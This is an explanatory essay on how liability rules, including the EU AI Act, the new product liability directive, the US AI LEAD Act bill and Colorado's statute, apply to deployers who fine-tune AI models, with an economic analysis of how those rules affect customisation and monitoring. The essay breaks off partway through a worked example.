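# How liability for further training of AI models affects whether deployers customise and monitor them

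## Training a model after release, and the ways liability can follow it

Liability for post-deployment training concerns who pays when an AI model causes harm after someone other than its original maker has trained it further. Companies, hospitals and public bodies often take a model that another firm has released and train it on their own material to make it better at a particular job. If the law makes them liable for harm the model then causes, they may monitor it more closely, but they may also decide not to train it further.

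Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, trained a language model at the 500-bed Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland to write discharge notes, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. They started from Mixtral 8×7B, which the French company Mistral AI developed and lets anyone download. They trained it separately for three kinds of stay (planned chemotherapy, acute coronary syndrome and acute low back pain), using 1,028 to 1,920 past cases for each. They did all of this on the hospital's own secure hardware.

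The Aarau study used old records and did not affect anyone's treatment. But a hospital could buy a model, train it on its own records in the same way and use it on the wards. If the model then left a blood thinner out of a discharge note, the family doctor might not renew the prescription, and the patient could have a stroke. In this example, the company that built and released the original model is the developer. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the model in its own organisation, and it is also the modifier because it trained the model further. The patient is the victim. If a software firm instead did the further training and sold the model to the hospital, the firm would be the modifier and the hospital would only be the deployer.

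### What further training changes, and who holds the weights

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Post-deployment training is any training that changes those weights after the developer has released the model. The usual form is fine-tuning, in which whoever is modifying the model collects inputs paired with the outputs they want, and a program adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the model's outputs closer to those. In continued learning, the weights keep changing while the model is in use.

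Further training now takes much less computation. Low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut, freezes a table of weights, *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and trains two thin tables, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), with *r* small. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* = 16, the modifier trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Aarau used a variant that also compresses the frozen weights, and two graphics processors were enough to run the models. The original file is unchanged, but this counts as training because the model no longer computes with the weights its developer released.

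A deployer can also customise a model, or adapt it to a particular use, without changing its weights. It can write instructions that precede every input, perhaps with a few worked examples. It can add retrieval, which is software that looks up relevant documents and pastes them into the input. It can also add filters, which are separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Brussels hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server. For each question a doctor asks, the software adds as many as 20 documents from the patient's record, with a limit of 50,000 characters. The hospital is a deployer that customises a good deal without modifying the model.

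Deleting the instructions given to a model restores the original model. But instructions must fit into the model's input, while fine-tuning can draw on more examples than would fit there, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide for its cloud customers. Fine-tuning can also affect tasks that the modifier never had in mind. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that when the information company Thomson Reuters tried light fine-tuning, its models got better at the target tasks and worse at other things. A hospital that tests only discharge notes would miss such damage in other tasks.

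Who controls the weights depends on where the training runs. With downloaded weights, as at Aarau, the modifier holds the file and can test the model freely and keep it indefinitely. The developer can neither see what happens to the model nor recall it. When training runs on the developer's servers, the customer sends in examples and gets access to a changed model, but the developer keeps the weights. The developer can then close the service, as OpenAI is doing with its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI notified customers of the changes on 7 May 2026. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires their base model.

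The work of training can also be split between a customer and a provider. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers bring their own data and training code and the company supplies the infrastructure. One organisation may therefore choose the training data while another holds the weights, and a court asking who was "in control" of the model would have to decide which kind of control it meant.

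### The forms liability can take

Suppose the patient who had the stroke sues the hospital. Under fault-based liability, also called negligence, the hospital pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. It would lose if it had never checked whether the trained model dropped medicines from its notes, but would win if it had tested sensibly and still missed the omission. The patient has to prove the failure, which is hard. Hilbert (2026) explains in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that a claimant must show what the defendant should have done differently. With a model of billions of weights, that takes expertise and, ideally, access to the system.

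Presumed fault keeps the same standard of care but reverses the burden of proof. The hospital must show that it was careful or pay damages, so it would defend itself with its test results and logs.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. If a patient sues a hospital over harm from its model, the patient needs to prove the injury and its link to the model's output, and the hospital pays even if its testing was excellent.

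Vicarious liability is liability for harm done by someone whom one controls or is responsible for. An employer, for example, is liable for its staff's mistakes, so the hospital pays if a ward doctor carelessly signs off the faulty note. Whether a model can be treated like an employee is a newer question. Hilbert thinks agency law, the body of rules behind this kind of liability, handles the relation between a deployer and its AI system well, but finds it unclear how far that law extends to the company that originally trained the model.

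Joint liability matters when several parties contributed to one harm and nobody can separate their shares. The patient may then collect full damages from either the developer or the hospital, leaving the two to divide the cost between themselves. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the hospital also pays the developer's share.

Any of these rules can also come with a trigger. Under liability triggered by involvement, a party becomes liable, or more liable, because it took part, supervised or made changes. Our hospital would then owe the patient more if it had trained the model than if it had used it as delivered. EU law has such a trigger, called substantial modification, which is a change large enough for the law to treat whoever made the change as the product's maker. A safe harbour instead protects a party that meets stated conditions, for example a hospital that followed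 an approved test procedure.

Economists add a distinction that applies across all the legal ones, between care, which is how carefully a party does something, and activity, which is how much of it the party does. The hospital takes care when it cleans its training data, tests each new version and has someone read a sample of notes every week. Its activity is the number of wards and tasks for which it trains a model. Monitoring, which means checking a model's behaviour in use, keeping records and correcting faults, falls mostly under care.

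### Turing's child machine and the 2017 resolution

The idea that one party could make a machine and another bring it up is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950) proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to program an adult mind directly. He attributed an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and experience other than education. These correspond closely to a released model, its further training, and its learning in use. Turing also sketched a training method in which events become less likely to recur if a punishment signal closely follows them, and more likely if a reward signal does.

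He was not concerned with liability, but he expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine whose original design had been well tried. That describes the hospital's position well, and it makes a fault-based rule hard to apply, because reasonable care depends on what the trainer could have foreseen.

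The European Parliament gave the idea a legal form in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation. Its members worried that the 1985 product liability directive would not cover damage done by robots that learn from their own experience and so behave unpredictably. They proposed that, once the parties ultimately responsible have been identified, liability should be proportional to the instructions a robot received and to its autonomy. The more a robot can learn or decide for itself, and the longer someone has trained it, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be". They also warned against confusing skills gained from training with those that come from the robot's own ability to learn. They held that, for the time being, a human must be responsible rather than the robot.

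The passage makes the trainer's responsibility grow with the machine's capacity to learn by itself, yet courts would also have to separate what the machine learned by itself from what the trainer taught it. Length of training is also a rough measure of influence, since a short course on bad data can do more harm than a long one on good data. The Parliament was also thinking of physical robots, since its list of defining features included at least a minor physical support, which a program that drafts letters would probably lack.

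The resolution was not binding. According to EU Reporter (2017), the Commission could reject the recommendations but had to give reasons if it did. The resolution passed by a comfortable majority, though sources differ on the count. EU Reporter and Insurance Journal (2017) both reported 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, whereas the summary in *Civil law rules on robotics*, a page in the European Parliament's legislative database, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

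The Parliament asked the Commission to choose, after a thorough evaluation, between strict liability and a risk management approach, which places liability on whoever is able to minimise the risks and deal with the consequences, whether or not they were careless. The lawyer Andrea Bertolini, commenting in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), thought the second approach might be better for some kinds of robot. He also wanted lawmakers to begin by asking what incentives a rule creates and whether those incentives are desirable. There are two rival predictions about the effects of a rule that places more responsibility on trainers.

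### Two predictions

One is better supervision. The hospital chose the records, ran the training and sees the notes every day, so if it has to pay for the stroke, it has a reason to find the missing blood thinner first. Bertolini argues similarly for holding liable the party best placed to reduce the cost of accidents and insure against them. Good intentions alone may not keep monitoring going. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the Brussels hospital opened its assistant to all staff. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, but the volume of feedback fell. Griot and colleagues concluded that routine use weakens voluntary reporting and that hospitals also need automated monitoring. A hospital that would otherwise pay for the accidents is a plausible candidate to pay for that monitoring.

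The other prediction is that hospitals will avoid further training. If training the model makes the hospital liable, the hospital can escape that liability by not training it, and the substitutes are often decent. At Aarau nine physicians scored the notes on a scale from 9 to 45. The median was 28 for Mixtral 8×7B with instructions alone, 32 when the researchers added four worked examples, and 33 after fine-tuning. The physicians agreed poorly with one another, so the one-point gain from 32 to 33 is weak evidence by itself, although automatic comparisons with the original notes favoured fine-tuning more clearly. Some tasks may not need further training. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared fifteen downloadable models and found that some came close to expert annotators at extracting data from medical reports without task-specific fine-tuning.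 Where further training adds so little, even a modest legal risk could outweigh the benefit.

The hospital would also take on risks it cannot judge. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt those models are often smaller and less technically capable, and commercial secrecy can keep the developer's knowledge from reaching them. They argue that placing all the liability on one party makes it liable for things it does not know about or control. Taking more care does little about a fault one cannot see, but staying out of the business avoids the risk.

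Physicians at Aarau found fewer invented or inconsistent statements in the fine-tuned model's notes than in those from the other Mixtral versions. A hospital that abandoned fine-tuning for legal reasons and went back to plain instructions would not necessarily make patients safer, because it could be using a worse model.

Both predictions can come true together, because better supervision is mainly a change in how carefully deployers supervise their models, and withdrawal is mainly a change in how much they train. A hospital might train one model instead of the five it had planned, and watch that one closely. The two predictions conflict on monitoring. Hilbert cites a cyberbullying case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise their child once they had notice of harmful conduct online. Under a rule based on notice, a hospital that reads its model's notes every week will learn of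 faults that it must then correct or be liable for, while a hospital that keeps no records may be able to argue that it never knew of them.

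## Who the law now holds responsible for a modified model

A hospital that trains a model further is subject to two kinds of rule. Under regulatory rules, a public authority may require it to test the model, document the training and keep records, and can fine it for failing to do so even if no patient is harmed. The hospital may also owe compensation to the patient who had the stroke, and a court can order it to pay even if its documents were in order.

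The two are easy to confuse, partly because both use triggers such as "substantial modification". The best-known European threshold for modified models, one third of the original training compute (the amount of computation used in training), applies only to regulation. In its answers to questions about the guidelines that contain this figure, the European Commission explains that they apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws. A hospital can use far less compute than this to modify a model and still have to compensate the patient.

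### The AI Act and the change of provider

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency or rank job applicants. At the outset the provider is the developer. Under the current text of the law, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of these things:

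- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- making a substantial modification to such a system, if the system remains high-risk;
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

As adopted in 2024, the Act defined a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for. A conformity assessment is a formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. How this definition applies to models that change often is still unsettled. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities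 along the supply chain.

A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose, whether or not it trains the model. For example, a hospital that uses a general writing assistant to rank patients in the emergency department becomes a provider, even if it has only written new instructions. If it instead trains the assistant on thousands of its own records to draft better letters, it may remain a deployer, as long as the letters stay outside the high-risk categories.

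A hospital that becomes the provider takes on all of a provider's obligations, including the conformity assessment. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help its successor. Amendments made in 2026 specify that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. This partly answers Reed and colleagues' objection that modifiers are held responsible for faults only the developer knows about.

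The original provider can avoid this duty to help, however, by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that does so anyway then has all the obligations but no right to the documentation. The newsletter datalawgy reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that, under the Commission's draft of May 2026, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote them. The system's intended purpose then includes those uses from the start, and the original provider is itself responsible for a high-risk system.

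The high-risk obligations do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Article 6(2), which covers listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Article 6(1), which covers AI in regulated products. Until the relevant date, a deployer that modifies a high-risk system faces little risk from Article 25 itself.

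### One third of the original training compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Mixtral, which can do many different tasks. These rules concern the model itself, whatever system uses it. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. But the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who must comply when somebody fine-tunes a general-purpose model.

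The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out who is responsible for a modified model. Under the main test, as described in the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Since such changes are hard to measure, the guidelines use compute as an indicator. The modifier becomes a provider if its training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

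Few modifiers come anywhere near this. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters (weights) and *D* the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
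- Threshold, one third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Fine-tuning on ten million tokens uses two millionths of the threshold, so the hospital would need 5 trillion tokens to cross it. Ten million is a realistic amount for a hospital, since Aarau's largest set of 1,920 cases would come to about that if each case ran to 5,000 tokens.

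For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, because the number of parameters is the same in both compute calculations and cancels out. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. Low-rank adaptation stays even further below the threshold because it does not compute updates for the frozen weights.

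If a modifier does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. Our 70-billion-parameter model falls below the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes the capabilities associated with systemic risk, so the lower threshold would normally apply. The modifier would cross it after about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore reduce its customers' threshold to about a sixtieth of what it would otherwise be, although our hospital would still use only about 1/8,000 of the reduced amount.

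A modifier that crosses the threshold must document its own changes, but not the developer's work, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk for the modified model. These duties can apply even if the modifier keeps the model in-house, because the Commission counts a model as being on the market if an organisation uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights.

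It can also be unclear who modified the model. If a customer supplies examples and the training runs on the developer's servers, the guidelines call for a case-by-case judgement in which control over the weights may be an important factor. The Commission might therefore not treat the customer as the modifier, even though the customer chose the training examples.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, but it expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. For now, almost every organisation that fine-tunes a model can treat the rules for general-purpose models as the original developer's responsibility. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

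### Compensation under the EU's product liability rules

For the patient, the more important law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces the 1985 product liability directive, which the European Parliament had thought inadequate for robots that learn. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the old directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's own machines or in the cloud. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, courts should treat the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer. A hospital that became a provider under Article 25 of that Act would probably be a manufacturer too.

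A manufacturer's liability is strict, but the patient must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must presume it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

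A hospital that uses a model as delivered is not liable under the directive, though the patient can still sue it under national law, typically for negligence. Further training can make the hospital strictly liable, even without fault, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

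Product safety law is the first test of whether a modification is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the directive applies two conditions. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk. Suppose a developer released a model for general office writing and assessed it for that use. A hospital that trains it to write discharge notes changes its purpose and creates a new hazard, which is that a note could leave out a blood thinner. If the developer sold the model for clinical writing and expected hospitals to train it on their own records, the hospital's training would probably not meet the first condition. Neither condition refers to compute, so training on 10 million tokens could be enough to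 count as a substantial modification.

The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" is equally important, because a manufacturer keeps control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or can still supply updates. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service on its own servers has presumably consented to the training, so it stays liable for defects the training introduces and cannot use the ordinary defence that the defect arose after the product went on sale. Downloaded weights are harder to classify. A licence that allows anyone to modify the model looks like consent, but the recitals state that a manufacturer does not consent to added components merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them. Courts will have to decide whether a general licence counts as consent.

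The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can sue the company but not the volunteers who wrote the software. A firm that gives away a model as part of its business could find it harder to rely on this exemption.

Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to learn after release, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Continued learning can amount to a substantial modification. The product then counts as newly marketed or newly put into service at the time of the change, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. If the changes are large enough,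 a hospital whose model learns every week might therefore remain exposed to claims indefinitely.

A modifier has one defence of its own, which is to prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This works well for a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and an old, faulty door, but much less well for a language model, because further training can have side effects on other tasks, as it did at Thomson Reuters. Even after low-rank adaptation, every output depends on both the original weights and the added ones. The hospital's best evidence may come from running the same patient's record through the original model. If the original also leaves out the blood thinner, the fault probably came from the developer. This test requires a copy of the original model, which the hospital has if it downloaded the weights but may not have if a cloud company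 has retired the model.

Manufacturers, including modifiers, can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. They cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the victim. If the developer and the hospital are both liable for the same harm, their liability is joint.

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the defendant doesn't. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, including rules that require a product to log its operation. These rules weaken the previous section's idea that a hospital is better off keeping no records, at least where the law requires logs.

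The directive binds hospitals and companies only once a member state has written it into national law, and the deadline for doing so is also 9 December 2026. In a state that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. The national laws should differ little, because states may adopt stricter or weaker rules only where the directive allows it. The main exception is the defence based on scientific knowledge, which a state may exclude for particular kinds of product, or more generally if its law already did so. The same fine-tuned model could therefore expose whoever modified it to more liability in one country than in another.

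### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, much of it made by courts. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after it left the manufacturer's hands and that the alteration caused the injury. No federal statute applies this idea to AI, but the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do so. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site, lists the bill as in committee since the day it was introduced. It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first.

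Under the bill, developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties, and strictly liable for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, use, function or design.

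The bill's definition of "design" includes fine-tuning, so further training would count as a change of design. The deployer's liability would then depend largely on what the developer authorised or anticipated. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service anticipates fine-tuning, so its customers would often escape the rule if they stayed within the uses it intended. A hospital that trained a model for a task the developer had ruled out would not have this protection. The developer would escape strict liability only for harm that the modification alone had caused.

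Under the bill, a change that solely reduces or mitigates a risk is not a substantial modification, an exception with no exact counterpart in the EU directive. A hospital could therefore add a filter that flags missing medicines without taking on the developer's liability. Further training would fit the exception less easily, because training that makes a model more cautious about medicines may also change how it writes about other subjects.

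Even a deployer that did not modify a model would be fully protected only if the developer were solvent and within reach of an American court. If the developer were in the lawsuit and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that requested it and had neither modified nor misused the system. If the developer were bankrupt, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer could have to pay everything the developer would have owed, and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

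Colorado has an actual statute, although it covers much less. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took full effect. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and President Trump criticised it in an executive order. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

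Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending, housing or health care. Someone who deliberately changes a tool's intended or contracted use so that it begins to influence such decisions becomes a "developer" and must give deployers documentation about the tool's uses, training data and limitations. The original developer no longer counts as a developer if an unaffiliated party has changed the tool's use in this way.

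A company that trains a model only for its own use does not become a developer, because the statute excludes tools that an organisation develops for internal purposes and does not offer to others for decisions such as hiring. For example, a recruitment software firm becomes a developer if it trains a general model to score job applicants and sells it to employers, but an employer that trains the same model for its own hiring has only a deployer's duties. These include telling applicants about the tool and offering human review of adverse decisions where commercially reasonable.

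Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the statute gives victims no new right to sue. But it does require courts hearing cases under Colorado's existing discrimination laws to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination are generally void. The statute would hardly affect our hospital's discharge notes. Tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review can fall outside it, and most of its duties do not apply to hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law. The stroke patient would have to rely on ordinary Colorado law.

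Courts have begun to consider how far responsibility extends along the supply chain, but have settled little for modifiers so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida in May 2025 let a mother's product liability claims proceed against the company behind a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide, and against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The court decided only that her allegations were sufficient, and did not divide responsibility between the two companies. The case also did not depend on a customer's further training of a released model.

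### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence for the modifier | Defence or way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 (regulatory; obligations apply from December 2027 or August 2028) | Rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | Takes over the provider's obligations; the original provider must usually help | Keep the system's purpose outside the high-risk categories, or stay within changes the provider planned for |
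| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models (regulatory; not binding) | Significant change in the model, indicated by using more than a third of the original training compute | Provider's duties, limited to the modification unless the model has systemic risk | Stay below the threshold, as nearly all fine-tuning does |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 (liability; products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026) | Substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control, followed by supply or use | Strict liability as a manufacturer for injury, property damage and loss of private data | Prove that the defect relates to an unaffected part, or that nobody could have discovered it |
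| AI LEAD Act (liability; a bill, not law) | Deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor anticipated and that alters purpose, use, function or design | Liability as a developer, partly fault-based and partly strict | Stay within the developer's intended uses, or make only changes that reduce risk |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (mainly regulatory; from 1 January 2027 unless delayed) | Deliberate change of use that makes a tool influence important decisions about people | A developer's documentation duties; in discrimination cases, a share of liability according to fault | Use the tool only internally, which leaves the duties of a deployer |

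## What the economics of liability predicts about customising and monitoring

Under the EU's product liability directive, a hospital can avoid strict liability by leaving its model unmodified, and economists would expect some hospitals to do so. They usually assume that an organisation chooses the option that earns it the most after subtracting the damages it expects to pay. They then compare this choice with the one that would be best for everyone, including the victims.

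### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how people behave under the two rules. In his simplest case, only the injurer can affect the risk, and injurer and victim are strangers. The injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, and a level of activity, *y*. The activity is worth *a*(*x*, *y*) to the injurer after the cost of care, and each unit of it causes expected harm of *l*(*x*), which falls as care rises. The net benefit to society is

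*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* × *l*(*x*).

Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, so its profit equals *W*, and whatever is best for the injurer is also best for society. Under fault-based liability the injurer takes the care that courts require and then pays nothing. Its profit is *a*(*x*, *y*) alone, so it expands its activity until another unit would bring it no benefit. It would be better for society if the injurer stopped earlier, when the benefit of another unit had fallen to *l*(*x*), the expected harm from that unit.

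Shavell gives the example of driving, where even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. If only careless drivers have to pay for accidents, careful drivers will go out on a whim despite this risk. Strictly liable drivers will only make trips that are worth more to them than the expected harm. Strictly liable taxi firms raise their fares to cover the cost of accidents, so passengers take fewer rides.

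Under a fault-based rule, our hospital would test its model properly and then train a version for every ward where one is at all useful, ignoring the strokes that careful testing fails to prevent. Under strict liability, it would take those strokes into account and not train versions for wards where the expected harm exceeds the benefit. In Shavell's model, some reduction in further training is therefore desirable. Strict liability does damage only if the hospital gives up training that would have done more good than harm.

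Courts could in principle treat too much activity as careless. Shavell doubts that they could do it well, since they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or in our case how many wards should have their own model. He adds that fault-based liability gives too little incentive for anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as research into safer technology. The same probably applies to some kinds of monitoring, because a court can check whether someone read a sample of notes every week but can hardly check how attentively.

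Shavell's case for strict liability depends on the assumptions that injurers are indifferent to risk and able to pay, courts judge care correctly, lawsuits cost nothing, and victims have no influence on the risk. When victims do influence the risk, no rule based on care and harm can make both sides choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The better rule is then the one that restrains the side whose activity matters more. Patients can do very little about a program that drafts their discharge notes, which favours strict liability for the hospital.

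Shavell thought similar reasoning explained why courts already imposed strict liability for keeping wild animals and for unusually dangerous activities, where the victims are going about their normal lives. He later argued in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that courts should not reserve strict liability for uncommon activities. On that view, training models would not deserve a milder rule just because every hospital had started doing it.

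### One hospital under four rules

In Shavell's analysis, injurers are either liable for an activity or not, and they cannot escape liability by doing the same thing with a less suitable tool. If only those who modify a model are liable, a hospital can escape liability this way by using the model as supplied. Suppose that each harm costs a patient €100,000, and that the hospital can use the model as supplied, customise it by further training, or customise it and also monitor it for €1,000. The invented figures below, in euros for one ward over one year, show how much this matters.

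| Option | Value to the hospital | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as supplied | 5,500 | 3% | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Customised | 7,500 | 4% | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Customised and monitored | 7,500 − 1,000 = 6,500 | 1.5% | 1,500 | 5,000 |

Customising makes the model more useful but slightly more dangerous, and monitoring removes more danger than customising adds. The best outcome is therefore a model that is both customised and monitored. The next table shows what the hospital would keep from each option, after expected damages, under four liability rules.

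| When the hospital is liable | As supplied | Customised | Customised and monitored | What it chooses | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5,500 | **7,500** | 6,500 | Customises, does not monitor | 3,500 |
| Always, strictly | 2,500 | 3,500 | **5,000** | Customises and monitors | 5,000 |
| Strictly, but only if it customises | **5,500** | 3,500 | 5,000 | Uses the model as supplied | 2,500 |
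| Only if it customises without monitoring | 5,500 | 3,500 | **6,500** | Customises and monitors | 5,000 |

Making the hospital liable only if it customises gives the lowest social value of the four, lower even than no liability. Expected harm to patients falls from 4,000 with no liability to 3,000, but a customised and monitored model would have reduced it to 1,500. The hospital avoids that model because it would owe 1,500 in expected damages for it and nothing for the more dangerous model as supplied. It also has no financial reason to monitor the model as supplied, though the example does not include that option.

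The result depends on how much value customising adds to the model, which here is 2,000. If it added more than 2,500, the hospital would customise and monitor even under this rule, because the gain would cover both the monitoring and the expected damages. A trigger of this kind is therefore most likely to end further training where the training adds little value, as seemed to be the case at Aarau.

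The hospital makes the same choice whether it is always strictly liable or liable only for customising without monitoring. Under strict liability it bears the remaining 1,500 of expected harm, but when monitoring protects it from liability, patients bear that harm and Shavell's problem with activity arises again. Suppose a trained and monitored model on another ward would carry the same 1.5% risk but be worth only 1,000 after the cost of monitoring. A strictly liable hospital would not go ahead, but one protected by monitoring would, at a net loss to society of 500.

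### When monitoring produces the evidence

These calculations assume that every harm leads to a claim. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considered the case where many wrongs go undetected and a firm's own monitoring helps to expose them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restate her argument with numbers. Suppose that five employees of a firm commit fraud if nobody monitors them, and that the authorities detect one fraud in five. The firm then expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit fraud, but the authorities detect half of the cases. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it will not monitor, however large the fine.

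Arlen and Kraakman call this a perverse effect of strict liability. Monitoring reduces the number of wrongs, which lowers the firm's liability, but it also exposes the wrongs that still happen, which raises it. They give the example of a securities firm that tapes its brokers' telephone calls. Taping may deter some brokers from fraud, but investigators can also obtain the tapes and use them against the firm, as happened to the investment firm Princeton Newport, whose documents and taped calls became evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

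Our hospital has a similar problem. A patient who has a stroke may never learn that a model left a blood thinner out of the discharge note. If the hospital keeps logs and compares its notes with the prescriptions, it will have a record of the mistake. Suppose that patients can trace only a quarter of harms to a hospital that does not monitor, but all of them to one that does. If the hospital is always strictly liable, it now keeps

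- 5,500 − 750 = 4,750 with the model as supplied;
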